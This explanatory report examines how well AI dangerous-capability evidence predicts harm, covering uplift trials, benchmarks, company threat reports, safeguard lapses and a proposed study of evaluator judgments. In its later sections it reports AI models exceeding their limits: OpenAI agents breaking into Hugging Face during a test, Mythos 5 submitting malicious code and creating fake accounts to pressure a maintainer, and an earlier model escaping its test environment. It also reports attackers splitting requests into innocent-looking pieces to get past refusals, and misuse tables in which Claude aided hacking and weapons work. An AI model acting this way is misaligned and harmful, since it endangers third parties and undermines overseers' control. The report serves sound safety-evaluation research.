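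Other measures look somewhat better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (P = 0.059), and the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, more people completed each step with AI than without it, except for the last step of DNA assembly. After the low completion rates became clear, the researchers also added a statistical model that combined all the tasks. With it, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but no benefit is still possible.

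Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Among participants with AI, heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, and 40% never gave a model an image.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell many of these models, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, which left them little room to choose a convenient one afterwards.

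### Trials of hacking

A cybersecurity trial would need no laboratory, and a computer could score the results. But *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed just one undergraduate with no hacking experience, who used a system of AI agents to attempt problems from a national cybersecurity competition. Without a control group, the study can show what a beginner finds hard but can't measure uplift.

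None of the four cyber tests in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 compared people with and without the model. This matters less than it would in biology, because a model can run its own attack code but can't do physical lab work. But Tier 1 models need human input to complete large attacks, and without that comparison, evaluators have to guess how much a criminal with little skill would contribute.

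### Models released since the trials

Both novice trials mainly tested models available in mid-2025. Participants in the laboratory trial could use GPT-5 only from August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 only from August 18, four days before the trial ended. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra. Even Mythos Preview, the model tested in the protocol trial, has been superseded.

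In November 2026, SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the Active Site data. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the original conversations and handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did. The researchers think a new trial could find more uplift.

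After learning the original result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. They predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The reanalysis gives some reason to think those forecasts are too low, but better answers to old questions don't necessarily mean that more people would succeed in the lab.

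### What scores and ratings would have predicted

| Trial | What other evidence suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Novices at a computer | Models alone often beat experts on such questions | Novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests |
| Biologists writing a protocol | Mythos Preview passed its marks on three virology tests; experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift | Better procedures, but none complete |
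| Novices in a laboratory | o3 beat 94% of virologists in their own specialties; the median forecaster expected 27% to succeed with AI | 5.2% succeeded with AI |

Taken at face value, the benchmark scores would have been a badly wrong guide to the laboratory results. According to METR (2026), the researchers ran the trial because o3 had outperformed virology experts on troubleshooting questions and nobody knew whether that would help a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer. Writing in *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), whose organization makes several of these benchmarks, also call the link between scores and real-world risk an open question.

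A benchmark can overstate how useful models are and still have high cue validity, because a correlation is unaffected when scores are too high across the board. If each new model scores higher and also helps novices more, the benchmark ranks the models correctly even though it exaggerates what novices can do with them. The laboratory trial shows that evaluators shouldn't treat an expert-level score as expert-level help, though they may still have reason to compare models by score.

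The computer-based trial may make benchmarks look more valid than they are. Its tasks came from the same kinds of benchmark that evaluators use as cues, so some agreement between the trial's results and benchmark scores was almost inevitable.

The expert ratings of Mythos Preview fit the protocol trial's results well. The experts' median rating of 2 meant useful but limited help, and the biologists' procedures in the trial were better but incomplete. Anthropic had said it would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and 4s from at least a third of the experts as a sign of possible CB-2 ability. No expert gave a 4. The protocol trial did not reach its own threshold, but Anthropic still applied its CB-1 safeguards.

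This agreement is limited evidence for expert ratings, because both exercises used the same early version of the model. Virologists who forecast the laboratory results, instead of rating a model they had used, overestimated them even more than superforecasters did. Experts' judgments may therefore be more valid when they have used the model, but this conclusion comes from comparing one rating exercise with one forecast on a different task.

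### Why a handful of trials cannot yield a correlation

To estimate a benchmark's validity, researchers need many models, each with a benchmark score and a trial result. The Active Site trial had 153 participants but supplies at most one such data point. Even that result doesn't correspond exactly to one benchmark score, because participants could switch between models with different scores.

The two novice trials tested models of about the same generation, but one found a large effect on tasks done at a computer and the other found no clear effect in the laboratory. The models' benchmark scores were nearly the same in both trials, so they can't explain the difference. The trials differed in their tasks, their participants and the time participants had. More trials with different tasks would not isolate the model's influence.

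Anthropic has used its protocol task with three models, which allows a rough comparison with the RNA design test. On the RNA test, Mythos Preview did best, followed by Opus 4.6 and then Opus 4.5. In the protocol trials, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 and Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview ranked first in both, but the other two models switched places, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

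That number is almost meaningless because three models can be ranked in only six orders, so even perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in six. People using Opus 4.5 also had four days to finish instead of three, which might explain why they did better than those using Opus 4.6.

Testing more models would reduce the uncertainty slowly. Suppose researchers tested four models and found a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and uplift. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval would run from −0.70 to almost 1. With thirty models and the same correlation, it would run from 0.62 to 0.90. Participants in the Active Site trial spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory (153 people × 37 sessions × 4 hours), so thirty such trials would take about 680,000 hours, and most of the models would be obsolete before researchers finished.

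These intervals also hold only if each trial measures uplift exactly. A trial whose own interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 adds a lot of noise, which would tend to make a valid benchmark look less valid. If evaluators read a trial's results before reaching a verdict, that trial can't be an independent check on the verdict.

For now, the trials are more useful for checking specific assumptions than for calculating how much weight to give evidence. For example, they count against the assumption that a novice can extract all the information a model contains. They can also test whether laboratory work is too difficult for novices no matter how good the advice is.

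### Whether hands-on difficulty is reassuring

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera calls it the missing factor in assessments of AI and biological risk. On this view, laboratory skill depends on muscle memory and the senses, and people learn it from mentors rather than from text. An evaluator who agrees should give high benchmark scores less weight, because written knowledge is not the main obstacle.

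Trained scientists seem to have a related experience. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Anthropic warns that even a perfect written procedure would leave a significant gap between plan and execution, because the work is difficult for experts too.

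Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the main case against taking comfort from this in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. From this case and past efforts to document virus production, they identify elements of technical success that a language model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

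The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can succeed at difficult technical work. It doesn't show how often such people fail, because failed attempts attract less attention. Chemical synthesis may also require different skills from keeping cells alive. Brent and McKelvey conclude that the models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, but nobody followed the models' instructions in a laboratory. The novices in the Active Site trial had newer models, and nearly all of them failed at a simplified version of the work.

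*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, argues more narrowly that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. This could be true even if the more advanced techniques take years to learn.

The laboratory results provide evidence both for and against the view that tacit skill is a barrier. About 95% of people with AI failed to finish the core tasks, and both the AI and internet-only groups preferred videos to any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters. But 55.3% of people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends so much on tacit skill. In Anthropic's small 2024 pilot, all participants, including those without AI, did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work.

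The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues provides the best evidence about why people failed, at least in DNA assembly. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people with AI had used the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their final attempt. In the original study, it had looked as if most people failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials were recorded as requesting the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many had in fact requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct.

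About half of the 60 people had a plan that could not have worked, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory.

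The same figures also support the other side, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose a part of the work that can be done entirely on a computer, where they expected models to be most useful. Wrong advice may explain fewer of the failures in producing the virus.

The difference between wrong advice and poor manual skill matters to evaluators mainly because better models can correct the advice within a year, while manual skill improves only with practice. An evaluator who attributes every failure in the trial to tacit knowledge will expect the next model to change little, but one who attributes half of the DNA assembly failures to bad advice will expect noticeably better results when the trial is repeated.

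Models may also become able to advise on work that now requires skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Older benchmarks may miss the failed experiments and unclear images that are part of everyday laboratory work. A novice who can show a model a photograph of dying cells and get a correct diagnosis no longer needs a mentor for that part of the work.

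## Whether the evidence predicts harm: recorded misuse and incidents

Uplift trials measure what volunteers can do with a model on a harmless task. Records of misuse come closer to actual harm because they show what spies, criminals and propagandists did with models. AI companies compile these records by monitoring their own services. They ban the people they catch and publish some of the cases in threat reports.

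The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (secretly training one model on another's answers). The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Fable or the Mythos models, for which Anthropic has argued its verdicts on dangerous capabilities in most detail.

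### What made the harm possible

| Who | Aim | What they had or stole | What Claude did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian spies | Intelligence on Ukraine and its allies | Custom hacking tools | Automated most steps and repaired tools that defenders had detected | Mail from at least eight organizations; over 300,000 identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | Money | Stolen login credentials | Explored victims' systems and copied data | Data from about 200 customers of one software supplier |
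| One French-speaking activist | Exposing a political movement | Stolen keys to AI services | Helped to break in and to build a search engine for personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Russian-speaking propagandist | Influence in the Central African Republic | Access to a radio station | Wrote scripts, contracts and staff ratings | Daily broadcasts |
| French advertising agency | Political influence for paying clients | About 70 fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | At least 8,913 articles, with little real audience |
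| Chinese app studio | Money | More than 20 dating apps | Played over 4,700 invented people | Conversations with at least 25,000 users |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Guided missiles | Rocket hardware | Wrote guidance software | One test firing, apparently a failure |

In most of these cases, Claude supplied labour rather than rare knowledge, and it sped up the work. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic measures uplift in such cases by speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group, so it can only estimate how the same people would have done without AI.

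The two propaganda cases show that the amount of AI writing is a poor predictor of harm. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. The advertising agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages but reached only Category 2, while the propagandist with a radio station reached Category 4. Anthropic caught the agency early, which may explain part of the gap. But it reports the same pattern across its nine influence cases, in which the operations carried by state media reached the widest real audiences.

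OpenAI's most serious influence case also fits this pattern. The company rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the operation's fake research centre published was original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

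In the corresponding test before release, Anthropic checked whether a version of Opus 5 without safety training could run an influence campaign by itself, and found it well below that level. In the Central African case, a person supplied the topics and talking points and the radio station supplied the audience, so evaluators would have learned almost nothing about that kind of harm from a low score on the test.

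Autonomy is also a poor predictor of how severe a single cyberattack will be. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. It argues that autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, so attackers go after victims who previously weren't worth the trouble. Evaluators who want to predict total harm should therefore still consider autonomy.

### Scientists with unknown aims

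The five biology cases are harder to count as harm. In one, a researcher wanted help with a grant application for experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Another researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The other two concerned toxins and venoms, which can be the basis of medicines as well as weapons.

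Anthropic banned accounts in these cases but does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz of the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, described the people involved as state-sponsored weapons developers. A researcher who accepts Weber's description would count five attempts to misuse Claude for weapons, though Anthropic's account does not establish any. Testing evaluators' evidence against these cases would therefore mean testing it against another expert's opinion, which is also the weakness of the medical studies that scored doctors against a colleague.

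These scientists also don't match the people described in Anthropic's thresholds. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and CB-2 now concerns teams that lack rare experts. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly helped with clerical data analysis and study design. The scientists seem to have wanted an assistant to speed up their work more than they wanted to replace expertise they lacked. Anthropic's earlier, broader wording for CB-2 would have fitted these cases better.

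Five cases are too few to show which wording predicts harm, especially since none is known to have led to harm. But they suggest that evaluators should ask how much a model speeds up a programme that already has scientists and a laboratory.

### Familiar attacks and new flaws

Critics of capability verdicts often argue that evaluators look for brilliance when attackers profit from cheap, fast routine work. Anthropic's threat report gives this some support, describing the attacks as familiar ones, such as phishing and the use of stolen credentials, and noting that none depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. Since Anthropic published its most notable and novel cases, ordinary misuse is probably even more routine.

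Other companies have reported similar findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers, like other users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting.

The criticism applies more to the tests than to the threshold definitions. Anthropic's lower cyber tier covers help with known attack techniques, which describes most of the recorded cases well. The company has placed Mythos 5.1 in that tier, but none of the four cyber tests in the model's system card measures how many victims one person could handle at once, or how quickly a model could sort through a terabyte of stolen files.

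The claim that attackers use AI only for routine work is also becoming outdated. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had probably used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such case it had seen. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

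By September, Anthropic was describing a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. In one month, the group found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network appliances. It also confirmed several others in a major security product, which it tested in its own laboratory. The French-speaking activist in the table also broke into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw.

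These cases are in tension with Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 out of the higher cyber tier, which it made partly because it had not yet seen novel offensive capability. Within weeks, Anthropic reported that people had used weaker Claude models to find unknown flaws and to rebuild malware automatically after defenders detected it. Anthropic's description of the higher tier includes adapting to keep a foothold.

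The two statements are compatible if a new flaw does not count as a new method, and if an operation does not count as the model's own when people chose its targets and workflow. This reading is defensible but narrow. Evaluators who gave more weight to misuse of earlier models could reasonably have reached the opposite verdict.

### Why catastrophes may have different causes

The best defence of the evaluators is that they are trying to prevent catastrophes, and common harms may be of little use in predicting them. Most injuries at a chemical plant might be slips and falls, but an inspector who checked only the floors would miss the cause of an explosion.

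AI that helps thieves with routine work, so that they can make more attempts, can do almost as much damage as AI that makes them perfectly skilled. In a made-up example, thieves make 1,000 attempts a year and 30% succeed, for 300 thefts. If AI lets them make three times as many attempts at the same success rate, there will be 900 thefts. If it instead makes all of the original 1,000 attempts succeed, there will be 1,000.

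Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Someone would succeed about once a century. Tripling the number of attempts would make that three times a century, but increasing each group's chance to 5% would make it 50. When nearly every attempt fails for lack of skill, evaluators are right to look mainly for expert ability.

The defence works less well if the attacker already has the skill. A state laboratory with a 30% chance of success is in the same position as the thieves, and a model that tripled the pace of the laboratory's experiments could matter a great deal even if it contributed no original ideas. Automating routine hacking could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example if thousands of ordinary break-ins hit hospitals at once. Whether expert ability deserves most of the weight depends on which of these attackers evaluators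 have in mind.

The thresholds for biology, AI research and cyber don't cover some recorded harm. For example, Anthropic's six conventional weapons cases include a Russia-based team that designed a drone swarm able to choose human targets. The company has since built tests of weapons engineering and of finding people from limited information. In this case evaluators used records of misuse to decide what to measure, which may be a better use for them than calculating weights.

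### Cases missing from the record

Threat reports contain only cases that someone noticed, so they may miss the attackers who are best at disguising their requests. Anthropic warns that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated attackers, because careful ones make each request look harmless. In one case it describes, Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian user's openly malicious requests, but the user got past it more often after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

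The company also can't see some activity. The Yemeni engineers had built a simulation toolkit that does not need Claude, and a Chinese military researcher ran another model on an internal network. Google sees more because its staff also investigate break-ins at other organizations, which may help explain how it found the criminals' new exploit. Google does not think they made the exploit with its Gemini models.

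Companies then choose which of the detected cases to publish. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has case studies of scams, covert influence and the targeting of individuals, but none on biology. Anthropic said in September that, to its knowledge, no company had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Until then, a researcher who used company reports as the criterion would have counted zero cases because companies had disclosed none, and that count would have been weak evidence of what users were doing.

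Outsiders have few ways to check these choices. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that it had withheld logs of several security incidents involving its models and had not fully answered most of his questions about them.

The published cases also come without figures for total use, so they can't show how often each model is misused. Anthropic sells Haiku, Sonnet and Opus widely but restricts direct access to Mythos, so the cheaper models would produce more cases even if users of every model were equally likely to misuse it. Anthropic said in June that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, which is a reason to expect no new kind of danger from it. But misuse of less capable models may still add up to more harm than misuse of the most capable one.

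Anthropic once counted ordinary cases along with alarming ones. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Regular counts like this would be much more useful for estimating cue validity than a collection of the worst examples.

### When a correct warning prevents the harm

Safeguards make it harder to check whether a danger rating was right, because they prevent the misuse that would confirm it. Suppose a strong model would lead to 100 serious cases of misuse without filters, and a weaker one to 20. Evaluators correctly rate the strong model as more dangerous, so the company gives it filters that stop 95% of the cases and releases the weaker model without filters. There are then 5 cases for the strong model and 20 for the weaker one. A researcher who compared the ratings with these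 outcomes would wrongly conclude that the evaluators had ranked the models backwards.

A similar effect probably partly explains why Fable and Mythos don't appear in Anthropic's cases. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the filters on stronger models blocked the work. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards interfered, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model.

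Safeguards can move misuse to other models as well as prevent it. The platform behind the chikungunya application learned to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. If harm followed, it would appear in the competitor's record and not in Anthropic's. Researchers would need to combine records from several companies to see a safeguard's total effect.

Counting blocked requests instead of successful misuse wouldn't solve the problem, because companies change what they block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, for example, describes a loosening of Fable 5's filters. After a change like that, the number of blocked requests falls even if users ask the same things.

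### Eleven months without biology filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters were accidentally off on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers, so they could not suppress misuse there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's August Risk Report, says that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged.

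Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers in CB-1. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

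Finding no cases among 50,000 contractors is good evidence that misuse was uncommon among them. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3 ÷ 50,000, or about one person in 17,000. If the search caught only half of misusers, the limit doubles to about one in 8,300. The 133 million exchanges make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they came from the same 50,000 people.

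Finding no misuse among the 50,000 contractors is very weak evidence about whether the models were dangerous. Suppose one person in a million would try to build a biological weapon given a capable assistant. The expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.05, so there is a 95% chance that the group included no such person. Finding no misuse would then be at most 1.00 ÷ 0.95 = 1.05 times as likely with harmless models as with very dangerous ones. Most of the contractors presumably didn't know that the filters were off, which weakens the evidence further.

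The search could also have missed an attacker working as a red-teamer. Anthropic thinks an attacker could have obtained such a job, which would have provided an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Yet staff read only 30 red-teaming transcripts. If they drew those at random from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, a single malicious transcript in that group had a 92% chance of going unread. Sonnet 5 might also have failed to flag a contractor who split a project into innocent-looking questions.

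Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. The original rating had not considered the contractor platforms. Weighting the biology tests better would not have corrected that error, because the missing evidence concerned the safeguards, not the model.

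In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access without biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Its published misuse cases include no Mythos models, so they are not a complete record of unauthorized access.

### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

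In two incidents in July, AI systems caused trouble outside the tests they were taking, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the episode in October and said that no harm resulted.

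Earlier evidence had pointed towards both. High scores on hacking tests had shown that such models had the skill, and other signs suggested that they might use it where they shouldn't. According to Casar, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed unauthorized communication between its models in late May, but that nobody escalated it. The Next Web recalls that Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, had escaped its test environment and emailed a researcher. This evidence was a reason to doubt that the test environments would contain the models, although it didn't predict the particular incidents.

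Rare behaviour is also hard to catch before release. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have a 2% chance of including at least one. The earliest of the three happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks why anyone should trust the company to notice the next one.

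In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the incidents and said that its other arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This comes unusually close to showing how much weight Anthropic gave the incidents, because the other evidence apparently did not change. Anthropic also published a review of the report by Claude, which had access to internal messages and described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". Senior people had argued on both sides, so they evidently gave the same incidents different weights.

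## How to measure an evaluation panel's weights and correct them

The July incidents revealed something about Anthropic's weights because little else had changed when the company raised its risk rating. Researchers could create such comparisons on purpose by writing short descriptions of AI models, called profiles, varying the evidence in them and asking evaluators to judge each one. No one seems to have run such a study yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists evidence integration and experiments that validate part of a risk model among the work still to do. The version below would take only about 90 hours of evaluators' time in total.

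### Profiles that evaluators would believe

The study should cover one threat at a time, such as CB-1 (help for people with basic training). Each profile would be one page, omit the model's name, and give five cues: a virology benchmark score, the red teamers' usefulness rating, the effect found in a laboratory trial, a rating of staff impressions, and the model's position on a general capability index. Similar tests should share one cue. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on one common factor, so a second benchmark would add length but little information.

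The profiles should also state how each cue was measured. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts did. Those benchmarks test for harmful behaviour, but capability scores may have the same problem. If the method varied between profiles, evaluators might discount some scores without saying so, and the researchers would mistake that for a low weight.

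The hardest choice is between realistic and factorial profiles. Realistic profiles keep the correlations between cues found in actual models, while factorial profiles combine every level of each cue with every level of the others. Five cues with two levels each require 2⁵ = 32 factorial profiles.

McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains why realistic profiles are inefficient. Researchers can distinguish evaluators who rely on different cues only in cases where the cues disagree, and a realistic set contains few such cases. *One Capability or Many?* cites research in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. If all five cues correlated that strongly, researchers would need about 140 profiles to match the precision of 50 profiles with uncorrelated cues.

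Factorial profiles solve this problem but describe some models that could not exist, such as one that scores very high on the virology test, greatly impresses red teamers and makes novices perform worse in the laboratory. McClelland warns that absurd cases produce arbitrary judgments and lead experts to dismiss the whole task. He recommends adding plausible extreme cases to a realistic set.

This study could use 40 realistic profiles and 20 unusual ones. If the cues in the unusual profiles were unrelated on average, the typical correlation across all 60 would fall from 0.73 to about 0.5, and the margin of error on each weight would shrink by about a quarter. The unusual profiles could be based on real models for which the evidence conflicts. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found it more useful. The researchers could then apply each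 judge's formula to the 40 realistic profiles alone to estimate how it would work on ordinary models.

Dozens of models have automated scores, but fewer have trial results or ratings. The researchers would therefore have to invent most of the trial results and many of the ratings, keeping them within the range that real evaluations have produced.

### Running the study

1. Before recruiting anyone, simulate judges with known weights and cut-offs, and check that the analysis recovers them. Morris and colleagues tested their own method this way.
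2. Have eight evaluators work alone on 60 profiles, with 12 repeated on a later day. Give each evaluator a different random order.
3. For each profile, ask for a danger rating from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no verdict on the threshold.
4. After the last profile, ask each evaluator to divide 100 points among the cues and describe any cut-offs they used.
5. Bring the panel together to discuss the 20 profiles that divided it most, and record a joint verdict on each.

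Sixty profiles is a compromise. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) reports one specialist's advice to use at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and another's to use 80 or 90. Judges in such studies usually manage 40 to 75 cases an hour, but evaluators would need longer because they would read a page of technical evidence for each case. At five minutes each, 72 judgments take six hours.

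The random order matters because one case can affect how evaluators judge the next. A moderately dangerous model may look harmless after an alarming one. *Modeling sequential context effects in judgment analysis* recommends treating the ratings as a time series to detect such effects.

Asking evaluators for both a rating and a verdict follows *Introducing the Bifocal Lens Model and Equation* (Beckstead, 2022), which is about clinicians who must estimate a patient's risk and decide whether to act. Two evaluators might both rate a model at 55 but reach different verdicts because one says yes above 40 and the other only above 70. They agree about the evidence but disagree about how much danger justifies a positive verdict, so retraining their weights would not resolve the disagreement.

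The panel's 20 joint verdicts can show whose opinion prevails, though they are too few to estimate five weights well. If the verdicts follow the chair's earlier ratings more closely than the average of the other members' ratings, the panel probably depends on the chair.

### One judge's results

The numbers in this example are invented. The table shows the regression output for one of the eight judges, with the cues and ratings converted to standard deviations.

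| Cue | Recovered weight | 95% interval | Stated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology benchmark | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 25 |
| Red teamers' rating | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 30 |
| Laboratory-trial effect | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 30 |
| Staff impressions | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 10 |
| General capability index | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 5 |

If the benchmark score rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, this judge's danger rating rises by half a standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 0.12 on the benchmark and 20 points on the rating scale, a model that scores 0.12 higher gets a rating 10 points higher.

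The recovered weights happen to add up to 1, so readers can compare them directly with the stated points. The judge claimed to give the benchmark a quarter of the weight but gave it about half. Across the five cues, the stated and recovered weights correlate at 0.49, which is within the usual range of 0.40 to 0.70. A judge with ordinary self-insight can therefore greatly misjudge the weight of the most influential cue. The recovered weights are also worth comparing with the company's written policy, since Weller and Barkett cite research that found a similar gap between organizations' guidelines and practitioners' decisions.

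The interval for the laboratory trial's weight includes both zero and 0.30, the weight the judge claimed, so it doesn't show that the judge ignored the trial. If the true weight were 0.10, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 84% of the time. Beckstead describes a study of seven livestock judges who seemed to use an average of 10.1 cues when they rated 128 invented pigs, but only 0.9 when they rated eight photographs twice. The tests probably missed cues in the photographs because there were so few cases, since many features were more strongly related to the judgments there than with the invented pigs. The original researchers had instead attributed the difference to correlations among the pigs' features.

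The regression accounts for 67% of the variation in this judge's ratings, and the repeated profiles help to explain the other 33%. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.80, about 80% of the variation is repeatable and roughly 20% is erratic. The 13% that is repeatable but not accounted for by the regression comes from something stable that the weighted sum misses, such as a cut-off. Twelve repeats are too few to be sure about one judge, because the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.94. If all eight judges had similar results, pooling them would narrow the interval to about 0.70 to 0.87.

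Over-reliance means giving a cue more weight than it deserves as a predictor of harm, so the table alone can't establish it. Suppose later trials suggest that the benchmark deserves a weight of 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.20. The judge's weight of 0.50, which also has a margin of 0.20, is 0.30 higher. That difference is slightly larger than its margin of error, √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28, so it would count as over-reliance. If the trials had a margin of 0.40, the combined margin would be 0.45 and the result would be inconclusive.

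Dropping a cue from the formula can also help show whether the judge uses it, because the formula may predict the judge just as well without it. Yang and Thompson concluded that nurses and students over-relied on temperature. Yet heart rate, breathing and consciousness alone predicted the judgments participants made on paper as well as all five cues did. Temperature may have seemed to carry weight partly because it was correlated with the cues people were using.

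### Eight judges and possible cut-offs

With a panel this small, the judge with the most extreme weight may simply have had the noisiest data. A multilevel model analyses all the judges together and moves each estimate toward the panel's average:

adjusted weight = panel average + trust × (judge's own weight − panel average)

trust = S² ÷ (S² + E²)

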